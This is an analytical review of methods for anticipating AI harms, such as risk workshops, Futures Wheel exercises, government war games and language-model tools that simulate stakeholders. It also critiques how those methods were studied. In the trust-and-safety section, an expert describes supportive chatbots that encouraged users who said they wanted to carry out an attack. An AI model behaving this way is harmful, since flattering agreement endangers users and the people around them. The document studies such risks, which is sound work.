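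The evidence that writers add their own experience is mixed. Several Polish participants connected AI disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine, which could reflect life in a neighbouring country or the Polish news. Alejandro's dilemma seems more likely to come from knowledge of a job, as does professional writers' request for copyright protection. Neither survey asked participants where their ideas came from. Asking whether they had seen anything similar happen, and to whom, would take a minute to answer and help researchers tell which ideas came from experience and which were picked up elsewhere.

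Researchers can also hire a professional writer. *Anticipating sociotechnical and ethical challenges of future digital mental health technologies*, by Aicardi, Oram and colleagues, describes a three-year project that produced two short science fiction stories. The team included the speculative fiction author Stephen Oram. An experienced author is more likely to recognise and avoid a clichéd plot. But two stories cannot cover the range of 119, and an author who has never depended on a mental health app may miss what a patient would mention first.

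## Workshops and role-play exercises

People in a workshop can build on one another's knowledge, which survey participants writing alone cannot do. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports an exchange among three experts on online scams. One pointed out that generative AI can produce disinformation in ten languages from a single prompt. Another added that the same attacker could put up websites in those languages and phone people to direct them there. The third mentioned texting a thousand people, each in the right language. Together, these individually unsurprising abuses make up a campaign that one person could run. A survey might have collected all three remarks, but a researcher would have had to connect them.

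Groups also lose ideas. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) mentions two well-known reasons. The first is production blocking. Only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget or drop an idea while they wait. In an hour's discussion, six people can speak for ten minutes each on average, whereas each would have the full hour if they wrote alone. The second is evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged. For example, a junior developer may not want to tell the head of product that the app's affectionate goodnight messages keep lonely users awake.

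Groups can also fixate on the first ideas raised. Once three privacy risks are on the board, the next suggestion is likely to be about privacy too.

Govers and colleagues kept their groups to four to seven people, because larger groups suffer more from blocking and smaller ones produce too narrow a range of ideas. Kelley and colleagues had participants write on cards for about ten minutes before the discussion, so quiet people's ideas were already on paper. A facilitator can also use a format that sets what the group thinks about at each step.

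### Free-form brainstorming, empathy mapping and the Futures Wheel

Free-form brainstorming gives the group a blank canvas and few instructions. It is quick to explain but does nothing about blocking, fear or fixation.

In empathy mapping, participants choose a person whom the system affects and write down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team do this for two people, one they could easily identify with and one they could not. For the companion chatbot, a team of developers might choose a lonely student and then the mother of a 14-year-old user. They might write under "hears" that her son is laughing in his room at midnight, and under "thinks" that he has finally made a friend. This reveals that a parent who would otherwise have noticed her son's isolation might mistake the chatbot for a human friend, a risk that a list of model failures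 would probably omit.

In a Futures Wheel exercise, participants write one development in the middle of a board. They ask what would happen next and write the answers in a ring around it. They then ask the same question about each answer, usually until they have three rings. They wait until the wheel is complete before marking each consequence as good, bad or neutral, grouping similar ones, and proposing ways to reduce the risks. The procedure is structured enough that researchers have also run it with simulated participants.

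Suppose that the development is "companion chatbots become mainstream". Part of the wheel might look like this:

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers take their worries to the app before they tell a friend | Friends know less about one another's lives | Fewer pupils warn a teacher that a friend is in danger |
| Widowed parents talk to the app every evening | Their grown-up children phone less often, because Mum has company | When the maker closes the app, some users have nobody to turn to |
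| Users tell the app about their partners | Lawyers in divorce cases ask for the chat logs | People stop confiding in anyone who uses a companion |
| Shy users rehearse difficult conversations | Some of them make friends and cancel their subscriptions | The maker has a reason to discourage rehearsal |

The first row affects the crisis filter from the hazard analysis. A user in danger used to have two safeguards, the filter and an alert friend. If friends no longer hear about the danger, the filter becomes the only safeguard, although nobody has changed it. The last row starts with a benefit and ends with a risk, which is one reason to complete the wheel before sorting good effects from bad ones.

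People can also intervene at several points in a chain. In the widowed parents' case, the app's maker could promise six months' notice before closing it, and a doctor could tell the family that the app does not replace phone calls.

Consequences in the outer rings are less certain. If each step has an even chance of following from the one before, a third-ring consequence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The decline was gentler in the ratings that Govers and colleagues collected for chatbot risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, average plausibility fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, while severity hardly changed (3.40, 3.44 and 3.46). A team that discarded the least plausible risks would therefore mostly discard those in the outer ring, where it is most likely to find effects on families and schools.

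The rules of the wheel may exclude some of them even earlier. In the version that Govers and colleagues used, a consequence goes on the board only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps out irrelevant ideas, but it gives each participant a veto over risks that only one person knows about. If each of five colleagues independently has an 80% chance of accepting an unusual idea, all five will accept it only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). It would be better to set rejected ideas aside and have someone check them later.

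### Help from a language model

Govers and colleagues tested whether a language model could make such workshops more productive. They held five workshops with 28 people to design a tool, then ten with 54 other people to evaluate it. The participants were students, researchers and company employees from Cambridge, Oxford and London, and many had a background in computing.

An early version of the tool posted ideas on the shared board every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version, which used GPT-4.1, responded only when asked. It could give a hint of a few words, refine a note, sort notes into groups or look up related cases in the AI Incident Database.

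In the evaluation, six groups assessed a companion chatbot, with one group using AI and one working without it for each of the three formats. Four groups assessed a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants, using only the Futures Wheel and empathy mapping. Five raters then scored every benefit, risk and mitigation. These were the results for the risks:

| Measure | Chatbot, without AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, without AI | Kidney system, with AI |
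|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.99 | 4.88 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| Ease of engaging with the risk (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 3.72 |
| Uniqueness to this use (1–3) | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

For the chatbot, the differences in plausibility, probability, severity and ease of engagement were statistically significant. For the kidney system, only the difference in uniqueness was significant, although the AI groups' mitigations also scored higher for effectiveness (3.85 compared with 3.68).

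The AI groups produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot, counting benefits, risks and mitigations together. Of the 79 additional ideas, 39 were benefits, 24 were mitigations and only 16 were risks. For the kidney system, the paper's text gives an increase of 22%, but its table lists 138 ideas with AI and 98 without, an increase of 41%. Thirty of those 40 additional ideas were mitigations and only four were risks. The tool seems to have helped groups more with proposing mitigations than with identifying risks.

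The ratings are also an imperfect measure of how well a method identifies risks. Raters give high plausibility and probability scores to risks they can easily imagine, which favours familiar ones. Novelty is closer to what a team wants when it fears it has missed something, but the novelty ratings hardly changed for the chatbot. The raters were online workers from legal and AI engineering jobs who used AI regularly, so they may not have recognised an important insight about transplants.

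Each combination of system, format and AI use also had only one group, so a single talkative or knowledgeable group could have affected the result considerably. If neither AI nor the format made any difference, the three chatbot groups with AI would still be the best three of the six by chance one time in 20, and the two kidney groups with AI would be the best two of the four one time in six. Having hundreds of rated ideas does not remove this uncertainty, because ideas from the same group are not independent.

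Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise participants already have. People who know what loneliness is like can judge and develop a suggestion about companionship, but few of them can do this for organ allocation. This is plausible, but the study did not include transplant doctors, the obvious group to test it with. The study also used GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models, so the weak result for the kidney system may no longer hold.

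The tool also changed how participants felt about the chatbot. On five-point scales, adjusted for earlier answers, confidence in carrying out a risk assessment was 3.80 with AI and 3.03 without. Sense of control was 2.89 with AI and 2.04 without, and anxiety was 1.77 with AI and 2.47 without. Participants with AI were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 compared with 1.97). None of these measures differed significantly for the kidney system. Govers and colleagues count the changes as improvements, but lower anxiety is good only if the proposed mitigations would work, and a team that becomes more willing to recommend a companion app after a risk workshop could have become overconfident.

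Teams mostly wanted the AI's help when they had run out of ideas or time. They preferred to think of their own risks first, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. They readily let it sort notes into groups, and they valued the real incidents it found, such as romance fraud involving chatbots. One participant said that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

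These preferences fit the researchers' observation that people more often described systemic and long-term risks, while the AI mostly suggested failures in what the model can do. A team that asked the AI for suggestions at the start could fixate on model failures before anyone had thought about families or schools.

### The Global AI Dialogues

Most participants in the study by Govers and colleagues could plausibly have worked for the company whose product they assessed. For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) instead invited laypeople: 30 in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The participants met in July and August 2024, for six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan.

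After a short introduction, the participants split into 14 groups and tried out a text generator and an image generator. Each group then chose education, public services or the arts and received a question such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" The group mapped the consequences in up to four rings, using a format adapted from the Futures Wheel. When a group ran out of ideas, the facilitator handed out cards with critical questions and examples of known harms. The participants then voted on which consequences to discuss and judged how likely and serious they were. Finally, they described a future they wanted and worked backwards to the measures it would require, a technique called backcasting.

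Hohendanner and colleagues turned the benefits and risks into requirements that generative AI would have to meet. The number of groups that raised each one varied by country:

| Requirement | Nigeria (5 groups) | Japan (4 groups) | Germany (5 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Education and reflective use | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety and robustness | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Privacy protection | 1 | 0 | 3 |
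| Governance structures | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Awareness of generative AI | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ecological awareness | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unequal access was the most widespread concern, but participants in different countries meant different things by it. Nigerian groups talked about the price of AI tools, unreliable internet and people who cannot afford mobile data. In Japan, participants worried more about people being left behind because they lacked digital skills or devices. Testing whether an AI tutor gives correct answers would not reveal either problem, although a very good tutor that only some pupils can use may widen the gap between those pupils and the rest.

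Groups also expected people to rely too heavily on AI answers and named teachers, booksellers and other workers who might lose their jobs. No group explicitly raised disinformation, a standard worry among experts, and only two discussed harm to the environment. The 119 stories about news had contained no environmental harm, so discussion and prepared cards seem to have helped only a little with this omission. A team that relies on laypeople should therefore ask about the environment directly.

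The table is weak evidence of national differences. All five Nigerian groups chose education, while the German groups covered all three topics, so some of the differences between the countries may be differences between schools and public offices. The participants were also fairly well-educated volunteers who already had positive attitudes to AI. People who reject AI probably did not sign up for a day of discussing it, which may explain why every group included generative AI in its desirable future, although the instructions allowed a future without it.

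Afterwards, 91% of participants in Japan, 83% in Germany and 63% in Nigeria said they had learned how other people view AI. Participants cannot learn this from a survey, and it may matter as much as the list of risks if the same people later have to agree on rules for a school.

The organisers also used this procedure for facial processing technologies, such as face recognition in policing. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags report in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* that the whole series involved 284 people in six countries. Groups discussing facial processing worried about losing their anonymity and about people changing their behaviour under surveillance. The procedure therefore doesn't produce the same list of concerns for every technology, though the organisers had prepared different cards for each.

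### Trust-and-safety experts

Kelley and colleagues held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts from 15 countries. The participants work in trust and safety, the field that tries to protect people from harmful content and behaviour online. These experts see how criminals use a technology. Laypeople seldom do, though they know how it might affect their own lives. Each workshop dealt with one area: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism.

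Google hosted a related workshop in 2023, organised with Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The resulting report, *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, discusses how the same AI abilities can help both attackers and defenders. Readers can now compare its warnings, and those of other older expert workshops, with what has happened since.

In the later workshops, experts in every area expected generative AI to make attacks faster, cheaper and easier for unskilled people. The findings about how the areas differ are more useful. For example, child-safety organisations rely heavily on databases of digital fingerprints to recognise copies of known abuse images. An AI-generated image is new, so it matches nothing in the databases. Offenders had already made new images of people who were abused as children and are now adults. The experts thought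 fingerprint matching would need fundamental changes.

Scam investigators expected an old arms race to continue, because they already use AI and can also benefit from better models. Election experts thought disinformation had overwhelmed their defences before generative AI arrived, so they expected a smaller change. If a company gave all three teams the same new detection software, it would solve a very different share of each team's problems.

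Some of the risks would be hard to find by testing a model for forbidden output. Extremists use AI to make funny memes and anime that break no rules but lead viewers to more extreme groups. Moderators have trouble telling a recruiter from someone sharing a joke. Another participant described chatbots built to be supportive that encouraged users who said they wanted to carry out an attack. A companion chatbot that agrees with everything has the same weakness, even if nobody designed it to radicalise anyone.

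Kelley and colleagues point out a risk in the safeguards. If a model refuses every request that mentions children, child-safety teams cannot use it either, and they may turn to less secure open models, which offenders already use.

The programme partly shaped the main conclusion, that generative AI empowers both attackers and defenders. Participants spent half an hour discussing attackers and then an hour on optimistic stories in which generative AI reduces harm in their field. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that this design may have influenced what people said, but think that open discussion and the experts' existing opinions counterbalanced it. If the last exercise had asked for stories about failed defences, the balance between attackers and defenders might have looked different.

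Google's involvement is another possible influence, since four of the five researchers work there and the workshops took place in its offices. It did not prevent criticism of technology companies, however. One participant constantly worried that these companies would replace human moderators with inferior AI to save money, because an executive reading a spreadsheet would not see which difficult cases the moderators had been handling.

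### Playing governments and companies

In a role-play exercise, participants act as governments, companies or individual officials and make decisions. This can reveal risks that come from how organisations behave rather than from any component of an AI system, such as two ministries each waiting for the other to act, or a company hiding an accident from its competitors. Governments often use tabletop exercises, in which an organiser describes a crisis and the participants discuss it in their roles and recommend a response.

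Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about the future of AI, first developed in 2018. It is meant to let players explore plausible futures and to make them aware of catastrophic and existential risks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. An expert in eliciting such judgements led the process of gathering them.

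Several problems recurred. Competition between developers destabilised the game world, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile. Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity was also critical, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game. These findings rest on what the facilitators noticed and remembered, so they are better evidence that a problem can arise than of how often it did.

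RAND, an American research organisation, runs much shorter exercises, of two hours each, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, and recommend a response to an acute crisis.

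*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports RAND's findings by scenario. In one called Two Moonshots, players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials who define AGI differently may therefore disagree about whether there is an emergency.

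Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. After an exercise called Viral Uplift, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, listed capabilities the government would need, including better biological surveillance and earlier warnings. Such a list is useful to planners even if the crisis never happens, because early warning would also help in a natural epidemic.

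*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet. Real officials are likely to know which ministry has the legal power to shut something down, and may discover during the exercise that none does.

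### How the rules affect the result

A game's designers decide what players can do and what counts as success, so they can unintentionally produce a failure. For example, in a made-up game much simpler than Intelligence Rising, two teams are building an advanced AI system, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A fast team always finishes ahead of a careful one, and teams that make the same choice are equally likely to finish first. Each fast team adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident, in which both teams lose 10 points and neither wins anything.

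There are 10 points to win. The table shows a team's expected score under two ways of dividing them:

| Choices | First team gets 10, second gets 0 | First team gets 6, second gets 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 | 5 |
| This team fast, the other careful | 8 | 4.4 |
| This team careful, the other fast | −1 | 2.6 |
| Both fast | 2 | 2 |

For example, a fast team facing a careful one under the first rule has a 90% chance of winning 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 10, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

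When the first team takes everything, being fast is better whatever the other team does. Both teams therefore race and expect 2 points each, although they would have had 5 each if both had been careful. If the second team gets 4 points instead, with the same players and the same danger, being careful is always better and sensible players do not race.

An observer who watched 43 races under the first rule would have learned mainly that people respond to incentives. Whether the races are a warning about the real world depends on whether being second in AI is really worth so little, which playing the game cannot show. The rules of Intelligence Rising stayed largely the same over the games that the facilitators discussed, so nobody can compare those games with ones played under different rules. The game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risk, which gives its designers a reason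 to include many ways for things to go wrong.

The differences among players in Two Moonshots are less open to this objection. People facing the same scenario recommended different responses, so the scenario alone cannot explain who wanted to act aggressively. The sense of urgency is more open to it, because a two-hour exercise that begins with an acute crisis leaves no time for consulting allies or waiting for better evidence. A government with three weeks might manage with its normal procedures. A slow change, such as chatbots displacing teenagers' friendships, would never come up in such an exercise because it produces no crisis for a committee to meet about.

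Organisers could find out how much the rules matter by changing one at a time. For example, they could tell players in half the runs that a rival country is three weeks from building AGI, and in the other half that it is two years away. If players bypassed normal procedures only in the first version, the deadline would be the cause. If they did so in both, the organisers would have more reason to suspect a weakness in the procedures. RAND has run hundreds of games, which is enough to try this.

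## Language models as generators of risks

The organisers of a strategy game must gather another group of officials to replay it with one rule changed. A researcher who simulates the participants with a language model can repeat a session 30 times at very little cost. But the simulated participants all draw on the same model, and none has personal experience of the harm a chatbot can cause.

### Tools built on single prompts

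The first tools to identify risks with a language model used it to fill in a form. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) started from an "ethical matrix", a table with a row for each group that a system affects and a column for each way it can go wrong. GPT-3 proposed most of the groups. For each cell, the tool wrote a short story that put the reader in that group's position, for example as a qualified applicant rejected by a hiring system. Each story ended with the unfinished sentence "you may be harmed because", which GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers then completed.

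This produced 4,113 examples of harm for five systems, and the researchers judged only 7% meaningless. For the hiring system, the crowd's answers covered an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per group, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the two together covered 13.6. The combined set had twice as many answers, which may explain part of the increase. But GPT-3 also wrote more than the crowd about poor service and lost opportunities, and the crowd wrote more about legal trouble and damaged reputations.

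All five systems made yes-or-no decisions, which suit a matrix with columns for false positives and false negatives, but a companion chatbot has no such obvious list of errors.

Nine responsible-AI professionals who looked at the results found harms they thought they would have missed. They also pointed out that the tool replaces the problem of coming up with ideas with the problem of reviewing them. Each system had about 820 examples on average, which would take almost seven hours to review at 30 seconds each.

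In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) present a tool that shows warnings about possible harms where people write their prompts. They interviewed ten Google employees, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm while building a prototype. Farsight uses the prompt to find news reports about similar incidents and to generate possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. In a study with 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using it. This skill may be more useful than the generated list because they can apply it to their next project.

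ExploreGen, another tool from this period, generates possible uses of a technology and, according to *RiskLens* (2026), sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories.

Zhou and colleagues object that such tools treat the model as a single expert, which tends to produce plausible but generic answers. The instructions can narrow the answers further. For example, Govers and colleagues' workshop tool asked its model for one risk in under ten words, labelled with one of six existing categories. The model might not have proposed a risk outside those categories, and would have had to mislabel it if it did.

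### A simulated Futures Wheel

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, replaced the single expert with a simulated group that followed the Futures Wheel procedure. They chose four products at different stages of development:

- a companion chatbot, already in wide use
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, in beta testing
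- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, in small trials
- a "death app" that would match people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying, which existed only as a concept

Each session used six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers call them agents, although they had no tools and no access to one another's answers. The researchers gave each copy an attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks and hardly any were benefits.

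Each agent went through the usual three rounds, except that in the third it had to give a "systemic consequence" of each chain together with its impact. The agent then labelled its own systemic consequences as risks, benefits or unclear. Another model compared the six lists of risks and removed duplicates.

The researchers ran this procedure 30 times for each product. The toy had the fewest consequences per run, 86 on average, and the griefbot had the most, 110. An average of 32 of the toy's consequences were risks, or 27 after removing duplicates, compared with 58 for the griefbot, or 47 after removing duplicates.

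The risks are somewhat less varied than those numbers suggest, because the model removed only risks with exactly the same meaning. One list for the companion chatbot includes both "Widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems" and "Mental health emergencies rise globally", which also burdens health services. When the researchers pooled the runs, new risks became rare after about the twentieth run. More runs with these prompts would therefore have added few new risks, but the model could have missed the same risk in all 30 runs.

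For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople completed a Futures Wheel on a computer, each working alone. The experts included teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot. Six experts and six laypeople worked on each product without AI help. Another 36 people could ask an AI for suggestions, but none of them worked on the companion chatbot.

Fröhling and colleagues report that without AI, the experts named 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20. The experts' range leaves out the companion chatbot, for which one of the paper's tables lists 30 risks from experts and 25 from agents, so the experts named fewer risks than the agents for only three of the four products. The lowest figure is the seven risks that three doctors and three nurses together named for the death app, which seems to reflect a short online task more than the limit of what they could think of.

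The lists differ in tone as well as length. Laypeople wrote bluntly and often personally, for example "I would make worse decisions in my life" and "A lot of people could die." The agents wrote like administrators, as in "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation". Neither the agents nor the 84 participants mentioned harm to the environment, which was also missing from the 119 stories about news.

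### How people rated the risks

A group of 170 specialists rated the agents' risks, and a separate group of 120 rated the risks that people had named. They included designers, developers, lawyers and managers, and none of them knew whether a risk came from a person or a model. These are their average ratings for the three less mature products, with experts' and laypeople's risks combined:

| Product and source | Ratings that called the risk systemic | Likelihood (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Background knowledge needed (1–5) |
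|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, agents | 86% | 3.79 | 3.69 | 3.60 |
| Toy, people alone | 68% | 3.71 | 3.44 | 2.54 |
| Toy, people with AI | 54% | 3.46 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| Griefbot, agents | 78% | 3.71 | 3.68 | 3.63 |
| Griefbot, people alone | 52% | 3.12 | 3.40 | 2.75 |
| Griefbot, people with AI | 66% | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.24 |
| Death app, agents | 78% | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.65 |
| Death app, people alone | 63% | 3.81 | 3.54 | 2.95 |
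| Death app, people with AI | 63% | 3.69 | 3.47 | 3.44 |

The agents' risks were more often systemic in every comparison. They also seemed more severe, but harder to understand without background knowledge.

The combined ratings do not support the statement in Fröhling and colleagues' abstract that the experts' risks, though less systemic, were "judged more likely". Risks from people working alone scored about the same for likelihood as the agents' risks on the toy and the death app, and much lower on the griefbot.

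Small differences are hard to interpret because there were two groups of raters. Someone who has read 15 statements about collapsing institutions may judge the next one differently from someone who has just read "Sales could go down". Only seven people, whom the researchers interviewed as "domain leaders", rated risks from both sources.

### Instructions that favour systemic answers

Much of the agents' main advantage comes from their instructions. In the third round, they had to list systemic consequences, which the prompt defined as effects on international markets, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Raters then saw a definition of systemic risk beside every statement. The human participants also went through three rounds, but a model is more likely than a paid volunteer to follow a definition exactly.

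Wording alone may account for some of the difference. A layperson wrote that "Human support networks fail" because of companion chatbots. An agent wrote that "Traditional social support networks weaken globally", leaving people more vulnerable in health crises. These are nearly the same risk, but only the agent described it as worldwide and affecting public health.

Two other choices probably raised the share of systemic answers. The researchers dropped products that seemed unlikely to have broad systemic effects, such as AI-powered exoskeletons for workers, from their original list of 13. They also showed each rater a risk that the researchers considered systemic and excluded anyone who disagreed, which may have removed the strictest raters.

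The researchers could easily test how much this matters by running the agents again without the word "systemic" or the definition, and having an editor rewrite the people's risks in the agents' style before new raters see them. If the gap disappeared, the agents' advantage would come from following instructions rather than from foresight. Even then, the tool could help a team that keeps thinking of individual users to consider institutions such as courts and hospitals.

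The seven interviewees, four of whom were doctoral students, judged about three-quarters of the risks the agents generated to be systemic. They rejected others as too vague, too individual or true of any technology. One said that data breaches "happen all the time" and had no specific connection to the product. Another doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse.

The interviewees also added 19 risks of their own. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse, and the message might never reach a teacher or the police. Blackmailers might use what mourners tell a griefbot. Both interviewees who discussed the toy worried about electronic waste, the only environmental risk in the study. The agents had written at length about failing child development and overloaded health services, but they had not mentioned the risk of a child confiding in the toy, which a company could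 address before the toy goes on sale.

Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should provide breadth and people should provide judgement. They are less consistent about novelty. They say the agents found risks nobody had categorised before, but also that models rearrange what people have already anticipated and do not find true "unknown unknowns". Their ratings fit the second view better, since the agents averaged below 3 out of 5 for novelty on all three products in the table. GPT-4.1 mini was a small, cheap model even at the time. In a trial, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run, and current models might also produce better ones.

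### Ranking risks by who named them

The six agents differed only in their attitude to AI. Zhou and colleagues instead simulated particular stakeholders, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist, and let them influence one another. They tested the method on a companion chatbot.

The process starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. A model plays each role and names other stakeholders who affect the chatbot or are affected by it. It then plays those stakeholders to name more. The software merges roles with nearly the same meaning and stops when no new ones appear or it reaches a set number of rounds.

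Each recommendation becomes a link in a network. The software removes weak links and any that would send information in a loop. Each simulated stakeholder then sees the risks proposed by the stakeholders directly before it in the network and proposes its own. The researchers compared random and hierarchical networks with "small-world" networks, in which most links are within close groups and a few connect distant ones.

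Finally, the software ranks each risk R by adding up the centrality C(s) of every stakeholder s who named it:

Score(R) = Σ C(s)

Centrality measures how important a position in the network is, and there are several ways to calculate it. Degree centrality counts a stakeholder's links. Betweenness centrality measures how often a stakeholder lies on the shortest path between two others.

In a small made-up network with two-way links, a developer is linked to a designer, and a teacher is linked to a school nurse. All four are also linked to a parent. Those four people form six possible pairs, and in four of these pairs, the two people can reach each other only through the parent. The parent's betweenness is therefore 4, and everyone else's is 0.

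A risk that only the parent names scores 4 by betweenness, while one that all the others name scores 0. Ranking by degree reverses the order because the parent has four links and the others have two each, so the parent's risk scores 4 and the shared one scores 8. Betweenness can highlight a concern that most people overlook, but it can also give a low rank to a widely shared one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between such rankings is a value judgement.

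They measured novelty on a scale that they converted to five points. These are the results for several versions of the system, with the networks all ranked by betweenness:

| Version | Novelty |
|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no network | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, 5 fixed roles | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.12 |
| Random network, 5 roles plus those they recommended | 3.22 |
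| Small-world network, 5 roles plus those they recommended | 3.48 |

Most of the improvement came from adding stakeholders, although the researchers emphasise the shape of the network. With only five roles, the small-world network did barely better than a single prompt. Letting those roles recommend others added 1.12 points, whereas using a small-world network instead of a random one added 0.26. A company could probably get much of the benefit without building a network, by asking a model who else its product affects.

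### What the novelty scores measure

The scores come from an indirect comparison. In eight earlier workshops, 45 practitioners had named 244 risks of companion chatbots without any starting list. Five specialists in AI ethics rated these risks. Zhou and colleagues then looked for matches for these risks in the output of all their systems. The evaluation used only the 108 risks (44%) for which they found a match.

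A risk that none of the 45 practitioners had named therefore could not raise the network's novelty score. If the simulated pharmacist had warned of such a risk, the warning would have had no match and so no rating. The comparison is useful for showing how well each system recovers the practitioners' less obvious ideas, but it does not measure their ability to find new ones. To measure that, the specialists would have to rate the unmatched output directly.

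None of the simulated groups produced a recognisable version of the other 136 risks, which practitioners had thought of in workshops of less than two hours. This is a reason not to skip the workshop.

The simulated parent received the highest score for suggesting that users could rely too much on the chatbot and neglect real relationships. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research had already documented even this harm.

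### The test with eleven teams

A second study asked whether generated risks help people think of more. Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Five teams read a report containing risks from the practitioners, and six read one with the same number of risks from the network. All the teams then built a Futures Wheel. They named the following numbers of risks on average:

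| Ring of the wheel | Teams with practitioners' risks | Teams with network's risks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the network's risks named more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 compared with 2.4) and slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 compared with 1.5). The network's report had fewer items under "systemic impact" than the practitioners' report (four compared with six), so these teams were not simply copying a list with more systemic risks on it.

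Eleven teams are too few for a firm conclusion. Two unusually talkative teams could account for the whole difference if each named about 17 extra risks, which would raise the average for a group of six teams by 5.7. The researchers report averages without a significance test. They also counted the teams' risks without rating them, so a longer list might contain more good ideas or more padding.

The reports also differed in style. Many of the network's risks were plain sentences about something that could happen to a user, such as taking medicine incorrectly after misunderstanding advice. Some of the practitioners' risks were fragments, such as "Possibilities of scams". Full sentences make it easier to ask what would happen next, so an editor might have helped the other teams as much as a network did.

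The study did not include teams that worked without a list or with a list from a single prompt. Without those comparisons, the result gives some support to starting a workshop with generated risks, but does not show whether the network was necessary.

### Simulated stakeholders and real people

The best argument for simulated stakeholders is that they can help a team before it has recruited anyone. A company planning a companion app might plan to invite developers, lawyers and a few users to a workshop, then learn from a simulation that it should also invite a pharmacist. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the results to justify the cost of recruiting such people. Several experts whom Fröhling and colleagues interviewed also found it easier to criticise a list than to write one from scratch.

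A model simulating a person may produce a caricature. When it simulates a widow, it writes what its training data makes likely for a widow, which may reflect what other people have written about widows more than what widows say themselves. Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce stereotyping by telling the models to explore what "might" affect each group and to preserve minority views, but they did not test whether this worked.

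Disagreement among simulated stakeholders can look like evidence of different perspectives. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had models judge risks from a fixed taxonomy on behalf of groups such as surgeons, patients and nurses. The simulated groups disagreed about 10 of 47 risks for a medical system, 14 of 25 for a self-driving car and 20 of 30 for fraud detection.

But their method can produce disagreement by accident. They described each group's situation in several paraphrases and counted a risk for that group only if the model named it for every paraphrase that produced any risks. Suppose that nine groups have identical views and that the model names a certain risk 95% of the time for each of six paraphrases. If the answers are independent, each group keeps the risk about 74% of the time (0.95^6). All nine keep it only about 6% of the time (0.74^9) and almost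 never all drop it, so the method would report a conflict about 94% of the time even though the groups agree. The real rates were lower, but without a comparison between identical groups, we cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from the roles.

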